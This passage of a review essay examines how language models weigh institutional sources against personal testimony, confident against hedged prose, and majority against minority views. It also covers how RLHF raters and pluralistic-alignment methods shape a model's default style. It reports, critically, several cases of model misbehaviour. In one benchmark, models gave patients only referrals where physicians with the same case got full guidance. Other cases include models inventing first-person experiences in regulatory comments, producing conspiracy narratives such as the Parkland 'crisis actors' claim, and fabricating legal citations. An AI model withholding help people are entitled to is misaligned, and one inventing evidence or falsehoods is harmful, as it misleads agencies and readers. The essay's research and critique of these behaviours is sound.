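If a model chooses table A 50% of the time without sources, and 60% when A comes from the registry and B from a social media account, it favours the registry by 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour the table in a particular position.

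All 13 models favoured a fact with any kind of source over one marked as having none. Eleven of them ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts, and the combined ranking put governments first. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74. When the models could answer that the question couldn't be settled, 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking.

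All the models also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and to accounts with more followers. An academic title helped an individual only slightly. Most models slightly favoured women over men, whereas earlier research on people had found the opposite.

Some preferences were weak even though the ranking was consistent. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the test favoured a government agency over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media account by only 3.4. Suppose a registry is right 90% of the time and a stranger 80%. If they contradict each other and exactly one is right, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8 in the registry's favour, which gives it a 69% chance of being right. A careful reader should then favour the registry by 19 points over even odds. By this hypothetical standard, the Gemma model favoured the government agency over the social media account too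 little, although the habit of choosing by position may have hidden a stronger preference.

The experiment also doesn't test testimony from people who explain how they know something. Its named individuals supplied facts such as a company's headquarters with no indication of how they knew them, and a registry is usually a better source than an individual for a date of birth. The resident who has lived across from the factory for nineteen years has a reason to know when the son's breathing improves. A model might trust a witness like that more than someone identified only by name.

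Repetition could reverse the ranking. When a social media account's table appeared twice under the same name, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version, an average shift of about 30 points. When a single table listed two different accounts as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government. Testimony should be weighed the opposite way, because a second neighbour who reports the same thing adds evidence that a second copy of the first neighbour's post doesn't. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

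### Tone, references and confidence

Schuster and colleagues used tables to remove the influence of writing style. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had earlier done roughly the reverse in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using passages from real web pages without the web addresses or page headings. For questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, they gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", then recorded which passage its answer matched.

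The researchers also had a model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made a passage less likely to win. Passages won substantially more often when they opened with an added sentence saying the text was about the question. The researchers concluded that models relied too heavily on relevance and largely ignored signs of credibility that matter to people.

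The five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now obsolete. Even so, the two sets of results are compatible, because a model could favor a source named as a civil registry without favoring an objective tone. It would then give the resident's account less weight because it comes from an individual, but not because of its personal tone.

More recent models do respond to at least one feature of tone. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident version and a more hedged version of each without changing the science. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

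| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

The effect was large enough to change decisions. With a cutoff of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. The researchers also made versions with features typical of native or non-native English writers, all of them grammatical. None of the six models significantly favoured either kind.

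Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that models reward confident rhetoric, but their comparison with the original papers suggests that the models mainly penalised heavy hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them.

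Some hedges may also have changed the claims. In a sample rewrite, a method described as altering a paper "while preserving" its content is instead described as altering it "while seeking to preserve" that content. A reviewer could fairly treat that as a weaker result.

Every version was still a formal research paper, so the experiment doesn't compare expert prose with testimony. A similar penalty could equally hurt a resident who begins with "I'm no doctor, but" or an official summary stating that nobody has established a cause.

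### The same facts as a story or a statistic

None of these three experiments gave a model the same facts once as an anecdote and once as statistics, or compared a campaigner's appeal with a neutral version of it. The objective rewrites by Wan and colleagues come closest to the second comparison, but they often changed much of the passage, so they may have changed its content too.

Anecdotes and statistics are hard to match in content because an anecdote usually describes one case and statistics usually summarise many. One solution is to use statistics about a single case. Suppose a resident near a factory kept a diary for a year, and their son needed an inhaler on 200 of the 313 days when the factory was running and on 5 of the 52 Sundays when it was shut. An experimenter could present those counts as a neutral report or as a story, and attribute either version to the resident or to the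 health department. A model would then choose between each of the four versions and the same opposing claim.

If the model chose the resident's story less often than the resident's report, it would be discounting the narrative form, since the facts and the witness would be the same. If it chose the resident's report less often than the health department's, it would be discounting the source. To test how the model treats advocacy, the experimenter could add a version that gives the same counts and demands that the council act on them.

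### Arguments in comments on US regulations

Public consultations show which kinds of argument a model produces when people with different interests are likely to object. Before finalising a rule, US federal agencies publish a proposal and consider public comments on it. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026 and built a test from 558 cases. They showed five models the provisions of each proposal and asked them to predict the public's comments, considering industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts.

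The researchers used language models, including some of the five they were testing, to split the real comments into separate claims, compare those claims with the predicted ones, and label the kind of argument in each. They report the breakdown by kind of argument for GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025.

| Kind of argument | GPT-5 Mini's claims | People's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as a complaint that a provision is unclear | 60.3% | 15.7% |
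| Technical | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Legal | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Economic | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Normative, such as an appeal to fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Experiential | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Arguments from experience almost disappeared, but they were already uncommon in people's claims. Arguments from values fell by much more in absolute terms. GPT-5 Mini's claims also took sides less often. Of its claims, 5.1% opposed a provision, compared with 30.4% of people's, and 85.9% suggested a modification, compared with 43.8%. In the factory example, it would be more likely to write a request that the council clarify its monitoring schedule than a demand that the solvent line stop.

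These figures describe the comments a model predicts, not the weight it gives to a comment it has read. GPT-5 Mini had to write short claims about numbered provisions, which left little room for stories. The researchers reduced people's comments to similar claims, which probably hid some of the testimony in them. They checked samples of many of the automatic labels by hand, but not yet those for kind of argument.

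When the models had to write full comments, some did produce personal testimony. GPT-5 wrote as a small-business owner in the Midwest. GPT-5 Mini, asked to write as an individual citizen, described seeing "friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town". The models invented these experiences, so anyone who submitted them as their own would be giving the agency false evidence.

GPT-5 Mini's heavy use of procedural argument looks institutional, but without special instructions the models rarely cited statutes, another mark of institutional style. They did so in only 1.0% of their claims, compared with 15.9% for people. Asking for legal arguments raised the figure to 85.8%, but the researchers think many of those citations were probably made up.

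Spangher and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the language of a proposed rule, with its section numbers and defined terms, leads a model to write more like lawyers and agency staff. If they are right, much of the procedural argument comes from pretraining and the prompt, and raters' preferences may have little to do with it.

### Agreement with unions, companies and individuals

Only 18 to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made. To see which people the models agreed with, the researchers calculated how often a model and a real commenter agreed when both addressed the same point.

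| Claims from | Government bodies | Companies | Individuals | Advocacy groups | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 68% | 59% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 60% | 59% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 41% | 44% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Other commenters | – | 77% | 86% | 71% | – |

All five models agreed with companies more often than with individuals, but only by 1 to 6 points, and the margins of error overlap. People agreed with one another more than the models agreed with any group. This is partly because the models argued both sides on 18% of the real claims they either agreed with or opposed.

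Four of the five models agreed with unions least often, though GPT-5 agreed with them almost as often as with advocacy groups. Three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, and the models agreed less often with safety claims (45%) than with procedural ones (62%). Adjusting for subject closed about half of the unions' gap in agreement.

Other commenters didn't often agree with unions either. In one comparison, claims from comments on the same agency's other proposals agreed with unions' claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23 to 36% of the time. According to an appendix, the models were no more opposed to unions than other commenters were, which is a more careful conclusion than the "fundamental skew" described in the paper's abstract.

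The models' predictions missed most of what people actually argued, at a similar rate for every group, including individuals. Among the real claims the models did reproduce, each group's share was within about 4% of what random matching would give.

Asking a model to write as a union member or a private citizen changed which side it took but did not make it better at reproducing that group's claims. Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other proposals helped more, raising the share of its claims that matched a person's from 18.1% to 24.7%. This makes sense for testimony, because an instruction about voice doesn't include information about what happened on a particular street.

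### Minority opinions in summaries

When a model summarises comments, the testimony is in its input, so missing information can't explain a failure to represent it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions written by people in the United States. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They scored how well each summary captured each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

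The study defined minority opinions in two ways. People who said their opinion differed from most Americans' scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When software identified opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. These gaps were small, but group size doesn't explain them, because randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

On tariffs, some of the unusual opinions took a common position but argued for it from personal experience instead of economics. The resident's account could suffer in the same way in a summary of comments about the factory, even if most other comments also blamed the plant. But the scores cover all unusual opinions together, so they can't show that the models disadvantaged personal stories in particular.

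Some gap is also unavoidable, because a summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every detail, and even one that gave a rare argument its exact share of space would capture it less fully than a common one. The scores came from a small model that the researchers had trained on people's ratings, and its ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48.

The groups identified by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who thought they were in the minority held fairly common opinions but expressed them hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The researchers suspect that this hesitancy made their views easier to overlook, which would be consistent with the penalty for hedging in peer review.

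*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) discusses a similar problem with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a joint statement from a group's individual opinions. UK participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the revised statements included criticism from the minority. But afterwards, participants' views were more likely to have moved towards the majority position than away from it.

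### Turning stories into formal arguments

Models could also help testimony reach officials by rewriting it in a form officials are used to. Sharoff proposes using models to turn personal stories into structured arguments, because official forums tend to favour formal reasoning and may ignore people who haven't learned its conventions. One such convention is compressing a clause into a technical term, such as changing "how quickly cracks grow in glass" to "glass crack growth rate".

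US rulemaking offers a practical reason to try this. Spangher and colleagues cite the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that well-resourced groups dominate the process by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies must address. A model could give a resident some of the same advantage at almost no cost.

The resident's account might become: "A child living opposite the plant developed respiratory symptoms when the night shift began. The symptoms ease on Sundays, when the plant is closed. We request air monitoring on both working days and Sundays." This version gives officials a pattern to check and a specific request to answer, but it leaves out the nineteen years, which are part of the reason to believe the resident. A model that rewrites as neutrally as the models that helped people with their essays might also drop the request.

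Sharoff does not report testing whether officials act more often on rewritten stories, or whether the people who told the stories would still recognise them. He warns that models trained to summarise news and official reports could misread or overlook informal comments.

Institutions can change their own language too. Sharoff describes iDem, a European project that uses models to simplify official texts for people such as migrants and those with intellectual disabilities. In the project's sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents, 92 to 96% of sentences needed simplifying.

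### Composite stories about school zones

A North Carolina school district with about 50,000 students took another approach and kept personal testimony in story form when it sought to redraw its school attendance zones, a highly controversial plan. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used models to turn 2,480 comments about personal experiences into 124 short first-person stories. For each story, the system selected three to five comments on a shared theme. Staff reviewed and edited the stories, which were published with citations to the original comments.

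Each story kept the first person but combined several people's experiences and opinions in a single narrator. A composite can show officials what many families have in common, but it is weaker as evidence because no one person can vouch for the whole account. Readers could check the original comments, but only 12% of the website's users interacted with the citations.

In another experiment, the researchers compared stories made up mostly of experiences with stories made up mostly of opinions. Participants reported more respect and trust after reading the experience-heavy stories, but their positions on diversity in education didn't change. The two kinds of story differed in content as well as form, so the experiment didn't test the same facts told in two ways.

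Reactions to the project were mixed. Some interviewees valued hearing from other groups, and the stories helped them relate to views unlike their own. However, website users' ratings showed that they felt less connected to groups they didn't belong to. Some participants in the experiment criticised the use of AI to write the stories, while people in the district broadly accepted it because there were so many comments to summarise. The researchers weren't entirely independent, since two of the nine worked for the district and five were consultants it had hired.

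## Whether institutional style is a bias or a sound standard

Measuring what raters and models prefer can't settle whether the preference is a mistake. A preference can reflect good judgment, as when someone trusts an air monitor over a rumour, or poor judgment, as when someone ignores a witness because of an accent. Critics of the institutional default draw mainly on two lines of thought that predate chat models, one about who gets believed and the other about how citizens should argue in public.

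### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about who the speaker is. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates this with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. After the city decided in 2013 to take its water from the polluted Flint River, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

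A chat model that summarised the official position on Flint's water during those years would have given an impersonal, sourced and wrong answer. But the crisis would not have drawn national attention without tests of the water, so Flint is also an argument for evidence that other people can check.

Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people lack shared concepts for understanding or explaining what happens to them. Families near the factory might talk about "heavy nights", when the air catches in the throat, while the official monitoring report gives only a daily average. An answer that used only the report's categories would leave out what the families noticed.

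In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson described two ways testimony can fail, testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) defines quieting as an audience's failure to recognise the speaker as someone who knows, and smothering as speakers holding back because they expect a hostile reception. A resident who asks a chat model to cut the personal story from a letter to the council may know what the council likes to read, or may have learned that officials ignore people like them. The resident's satisfaction with the edit doesn't show which reason applies.

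Quaresmini and colleagues represent testimonial injustice as the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility a listener assigns. If a resident's claims are right 80% of the time and a model treats them as right 60% of the time, the gap is 20 points. They count a gap as injustice only when it is systematic and reflects prejudice about identity. A model that gives an air monitor more credence than a resident about solvent levels is not being unjust if the monitor is more reliable. The experiments in which models ranked governments above individuals can't show such a gap, because the sources were invented and had no track record to compare with the credibility the models assigned.

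### Testimony in democratic debate

Deliberative democracy is the idea that political decisions are legitimate when citizens reach them by reasoning together. In *Against Deliberation*, Sanders (1997) admits that opposing this "seems irrational", but argues that a forum open only to calm, rational argument favours people who already have power and are used to arguing that way. She proposes testimony instead, which *Story as a unit in deliberation* describes as stating one's own perspective and experience in one's own words. The political theorist Iris Marion Young similarly wanted public debate to include greeting, rhetoric and narrative.

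*Inequality is Always in the Room* argues that deliberation can widen differences in power even when everyone appears to have the same right to speak. In Taiwan, elderly residents of the Losheng Sanatorium, built to isolate people with leprosy, could speak at official meetings about its redevelopment. Most didn't present their demands as ordered arguments, and they had little influence on the plans, though their way of speaking may not have been the only reason.

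In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young argues that people in different social positions know different things about how a society works. Hearing from them can correct the bias of whoever defined the problem and help everyone predict what a policy will do. On this view, the resident's account belongs in the debate because it adds information. Whoever set the monitoring schedule may not know that the boy's symptoms began with the night shift.

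Young was replying to critics such as Jean Elshtain, who thought citizens should leave their differences behind and seek a common good. But Young also rejected the idea that members of a social group share one identity or one set of interests. Her argument therefore doesn't support having a chat model guess a user's background and adopt a style to match.

These theorists were writing about citizens, who have their own experiences and interests. Their arguments apply most directly to whether a model considers what people tell it, and much less to the style of its replies.

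### From people to generative AI

Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's account to four harms from generative AI. A model can repeat prejudices in its training data, people can use it to fabricate claims that discredit others, it can misrepresent experiences it has no adequate concepts for, and it can give some groups worse access to information. They think the danger grows when people trust the model too much and believe it over the person it contradicts. An encyclopedic tone might increase that trust, but they don't test this.

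Not all of their examples count against institutional sources. In a 2023 test, the company NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 for 100 false narratives, and it supplied 80. One answer claimed that victims of the Parkland school shooting and their grieving families were actors. Another defended the detention of Uyghurs in the Chinese government's terms, contrary to eyewitness accounts. Relying on established news reporting would have protected the Parkland families, but relying on the Chinese government would not have improved the answer about Uyghurs. Because NewsGuard asked for falsehoods, the test is also weak evidence of how the model answered ordinary questions.

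In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) argue that conversational AI favors standard grammar over vernacular varieties, written forms over oral ones, and explicit statements over meaning inferred from context. They compare the strength of 7,613 languages offline with their presence online, and classify 27% as strong in daily life but almost absent from the web. This is good evidence that training text is missing, but it doesn't show how models treat oral forms of argument.

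### The case for impersonal, sourced prose

A chat model has no son and has never lived across from a factory, so it would be inventing evidence if it wrote about its son's chest. GPT-5 invented evidence in this way when it commented on a US regulation as a small-business owner. This is a decisive reason for a model not to give testimony in its own voice unless the user has asked for fiction. The reason doesn't apply to quoting a real witness, arguing from precedent or writing in African American Language (AAL).

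Supporters of institutional style can also argue that sourced prose is easier to check. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that people have good grounds to rely on an answer only if they can inspect its basis and challenge it. Citations alone don't guarantee this. In an evaluation they discuss, three legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some of those answers cited real sources that didn't support the claim, which a reader could discover only by redoing the legal analysis.

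This argument favors linking claims clearly to evidence, which an impersonal tone doesn't do. The encyclopedic summary about the factory mentions "two studies of similar sites" without naming either, so readers can't look them up. The resident's account gives details that someone could compare with the factory's shift records and the boy's medical notes.

A service used by people on every side of a dispute also has reason not to campaign. If one model told everyone in town to come on Thursday and demand that the solvent line stop, its developer could sway a local decision without living there or answering to residents. But balanced wording can also favor one side. "The health department has not established a cause" may be true because the department investigated and found nothing, or because it never investigated. Leaving out whether it investigated would help the company.

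Finally, many people prefer the institutional default. PRISM's international raters rewarded a neutral, formal tone, and the students who used AAL rated a standard English chatbot best in writing. These preferences are a good reason for a developer to start with that style, but they don't justify giving less credit to people who write differently.

### Encyclopedia editors and the chatbot

Editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia reached a stricter version of institutional style through discussion. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (*Editorial Alignment*, 2026) ran two workshops there, in late 2025 and spring 2026, to decide how a chatbot should present the encyclopedia's content. Four senior editors attended each workshop, and three attended both.

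Before the second workshop, each editor corrected three answers chosen from 20 that a prototype had given to real users. The group turned the corrections into a list of principles, then tested the list on four answers the researchers had designed to provoke them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written these in different styles: plain factual language, popular-science storytelling, the voice of a fellow middle-school pupil, and social media prose with emojis.

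The editors thought the provocative answers contained the right information in the right amount, but objected to the tone. They rejected anything narrative, figurative, chatty or condescending, and anything that made assumptions about the reader. In their final twelve rules, they told the chatbot to avoid emotional judgments and not to address the reader directly. They also told it to define essential concepts and use less jargon and academic language, so they weren't simply defending difficult prose.

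They accepted that this style would lose some readers. One said it was fine for an encyclopedia to "require our reader put in some work." Management cared at least as much about accessibility, especially for younger and less educated people, and was more willing to depart from the formal style. Participants in the first workshop had also found the prototype too formal for its main users.

The workshops show that people can choose institutional style for considered reasons, without absorbing it from a reward model. No readers took part, so the workshops can't show that the choice was right for readers. The participants were encyclopedia editors, so their preference for an encyclopedic style is also unsurprising. The editors had to move the system away from a conversational format, which suggests that the usual chat style is less institutional than its critics assume.

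The editors' case also depends on their institution taking responsibility for what it publishes. One editor said that the chatbot had to count as part of the encyclopedia. Other encyclopedias have been unwilling to take that responsibility for a model's prose. Enni and colleagues report that Norway's Store Norske Leksikon built a chatbot but didn't launch it because it hallucinated too much, and that English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 in March 2026 to ban the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. A general chat model can reproduce the encyclopedic tone without the editorial responsibility that gives readers a reason to trust it.

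### Voice, testimony and sources in the factory case

The arguments for and against making institutional style the default conflict less when a developer considers the model's own voice separately from how the model treats users' testimony and chooses sources.

If someone with no stated connection to the factory asks whether it makes people ill, an impersonal summary is a sensible answer, because the model has no experience to offer and no information about what the user already believes. If its sources include residents' reports that symptoms ease on Sundays, the summary should include them, since leaving them out would be a fault in content that a warmer tone wouldn't fix.

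Suppose instead that the resident asks the question and describes the boy's breathing. Replying only that solvent levels are below the legal limit would come close to what Dotson calls quieting. Agreeing that the factory is to blame would treat one case as stronger evidence than it is. A better reply would treat the Sunday pattern as a clue, mention that traffic may also be lighter on Sundays, and suggest keeping a symptom diary and asking whether the monitor runs during the night shift. The model could do all this in formal or informal English.

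Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to people with and without professional status. Karnatak and colleagues describe a benchmark that presented the same 22 clinical cases as questions from a patient and from a physician. Across five models, the physician's version received more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on reducing a drug dose safely, while a patient with the same problem got a referral. The difference isn't necessarily unjust, since a physician may be better able to use such advice safely, but the benchmark included people for whom the usual referrals had failed or weren't available.

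In the same benchmark, a physician rated some answers harmful because they left out help, and a language-model judge found no such harm in 73% of them. If a judge like this supplied the training preferences, as in AI feedback, it could teach a model to send the resident to the health department and offer nothing more.

The health department is probably the better source on legal limits, and the resident on what happens at home on Sundays. Always ranking governments first would have failed in Flint. But Flint became famous because the officials were wrong, and a fair test would also count the cases in which officials correctly rejected a local belief. A model can do better than a fixed ranking by weighing how each source could know the fact and whether it has a stake in the answer.

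### What raters are there to do

Whether a preference for institutional style counts as bias in the training data also depends on what the raters are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Because the evidence can concern either facts or what the public prefers, there are four possibilities in practice.

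Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the factory summary to the resident's account. Under Coyne's scheme, this result could be biased for different reasons.

| Raters' task | Suitable raters | What would make the 70/30 result biased |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's standard | People who judge as the developer would | The developer would have judged differently |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Raters misjudged which answer the evidence supports |
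| Give evidence about public preferences | A representative sample | The public is split differently |
| Decide on the public's behalf | A random or representative sample | Some groups had too little say, or the developer overrode the result |

The InstructGPT researchers openly chose the first role for their raters, writing that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Screening out candidates who disagreed with the researchers makes sense for that purpose, but not for assembling a representative panel. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in the evidence category because the company left the criteria to its workers and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

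Expertise doesn't remove the need for varied raters. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that people in a particular situation may notice harms that outsiders miss. A panel of toxicologists might judge every figure in the summary correctly and still overlook that the readings came from the day shift. For evidence about public preferences, Coyne recommends keeping the proportion of raters who chose each answer. A 70/30 split among representative raters would be accurate data, but a model that then wrote the summary 99.9% of the time would no longer reflect that split.

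Coyne leaves style mainly to the developer, arguing that there is no objectively correct choice between an excited and a neutral tone and that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. For political controversies, Coyne wants binding input from the public. Leaving style to the developer works well enough for contractions and emojis, but it is less convincing for rhetorical norms, which affect whose claims people believe. Coyne also says elsewhere that the community should decide whether a tone is culturally appropriate.

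RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. The factory question only partly fits that description. The developer could decide whether to use contractions, but how strongly the Sunday pattern points to the factory is a factual question, and whether a model should urge the council to act is a political one. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on such matters from suitable raters.

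Enni and colleagues have a related objection to ordinary preference data. Developers aggregate raters' choices without letting the raters question one another or revise the standard. The encyclopedia's editors could do both, which is how they discovered objections to tone that they hadn't been able to put into words. But management owned the project and could override even these experts' rules.

### Persuasion through procedure

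Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that preference tuning persuades people even when a model's responses aren't meant to change their minds. They borrow the media scholar Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, which is persuasion through rules and processes, as in a video game that rewards some actions and makes others impossible.

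Preference tuning spreads the wording that raters favour, and users see it with no visible author or motive. Lodoen and Orchard argue that each answer thereby promotes "correct" forms of expression. Readers can dispute a campaigner's appeal because they know what the campaigner wants, but they may not notice that a neutral-sounding summary also reflects someone's judgment about how to discuss a factory.

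How people find information also matters. A search engine ranks sources but leaves users to assess them, while a chatbot usually gives them a finished answer. Someone searching for the factory might find the resident's post beside the health department's notice. Someone asking a chatbot might see only a combined version, and might come to expect disputes to be summarised for them.

Lodoen and Orchard's argument is theoretical. They don't measure these effects or offer evidence that preference tuning in particular causes them. The autocomplete experiment with Indian and American writers didn't test whether people later regarded other styles as incorrect. The argument would apply equally to a model that was always chatty, so it is an objection to any hidden, uniform default, not specifically to institutional prose.

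Published rules make the default easier to see. The encyclopedia's editors can point to the rule that forbids narrative language and explain why they wanted that rule. Users of a commercial chat model can sometimes read its developer's guidance on neutrality, but they can't see the raters' comparisons or the reasons behind them.

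## Training models to serve more than one style of argument

Developers can give different users different defaults. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with different values and norms, has produced several ways to train a model on more than one set of preferences. Most of this work deals with what people value or what they know about a culture, so it needs some adaptation to apply to how people argue.

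### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully reflects a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a political school of thought or a value.
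- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

A model can satisfy any of these definitions without changing its style. To measure Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two fractions:

coverage = supported views the model gives / all supported views

validity = supported views the model gives / all views the model gives

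Suppose people near the factory hold four positions: it is making them ill, it is harmless, nobody knows yet, and the council should stop the solvent line until somebody does. An encyclopedic summary that reports exactly these four positions scores 1 on both measures, but it contains no testimony, appeal or argument from precedent. If researchers counted these forms of argument instead of opinions, it would cover only one of the four.

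The design of some systems causes this loss of style. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, that collects comments from models representing different communities and has another model merge them into one text. The merging model could easily reduce the resident's account to "some residents report symptoms". A model could instead quote the resident and the campaigner, which would cover several forms of argument without inventing anything.

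Steering has a similar gap. A model told to take the campaigner's perspective might write "Campaigners contend that production should stop", which reflects the position without advocating it. The definition could include steering towards a form of argument, but Sorensen and colleagues' examples are groups, schools of thought and values.

Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys better than answers to individual users. If 30% of the town would answer the factory question with a personal story, a model that matched the town would invent one 30% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose model has no obvious population to match, and that matching one would reproduce that population's harmful opinions at their usual rate. Overton pluralism risks false balance, which they suggest reducing by stating how much support each answer has.

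### Native speakers' ratings in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese

The simplest way to add other norms is to collect ratings from people who hold them. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,490 questions related to Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures and had nine chat models answer them. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question and used the pairs to train four small models with DPO.

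In testing, the models answered 150 other questions for each culture, in that culture's language. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
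| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning helps models that already have some cultural knowledge and does little for weak ones. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama's don't. Llama's Chinese score started almost as low as Mistral's and rose by 29%, the largest gain in the study.

The study also compares preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning. Training Llama to imitate example answers from the same collection left its Chinese score almost unchanged, at 3.81, so a few raters' judgments changed the model in a way that imitation did not. But additional pretraining can matter much more. Versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with extra training on Japanese text scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher in Japanese than the originals, and preference tuning then added only 0.1 to 0.4.

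CARE tests knowledge, social norms and opinions. Its "literacy" questions cover proverbs, but knowing what a proverb means is different from using one to persuade a council. The raters may have rewarded local ways of arguing when they saw them, but they probably saw few, because nearly all the answers came from chat models.

### Synthetic preferences from a values survey

Recruiting raters in dozens of countries is expensive. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead generated preference data from a survey of values in 92 countries, using 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. For each respondent, a language model generated everyday dilemmas from the survey answers and wrote one reply that the person would probably prefer and another that they would probably reject. A second step expanded both replies into the fuller prose typical of a chat assistant. This produced about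 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 for each of five countries. They then scored each version's answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. Training brought the scores closer to each country's published profile, reducing the average error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India.

People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared the trained model's answers with the unmodified model's and chose which was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answer 66% of the time overall: 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil was not statistically significant. Because of the question they were asked, the 66% doesn't measure which answer they would want to receive. The researchers also selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models'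 automated scores differed most, so the difference is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. Against a model trained on the Community Alignment ratings, the overall figure was 57%, which was not significant.

Writing every reply as an assistant's answer in English helps isolate values, but it also removes most differences in style. A respondent might trust a neighbour's story over a report, but that preference would not appear in either the survey answers or the pairs of replies.

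Training on national values can also make countries look more alike than they are. The five models trained with DPO differed from one another only about 18% as much as the countries' real profiles did. With supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 30%.

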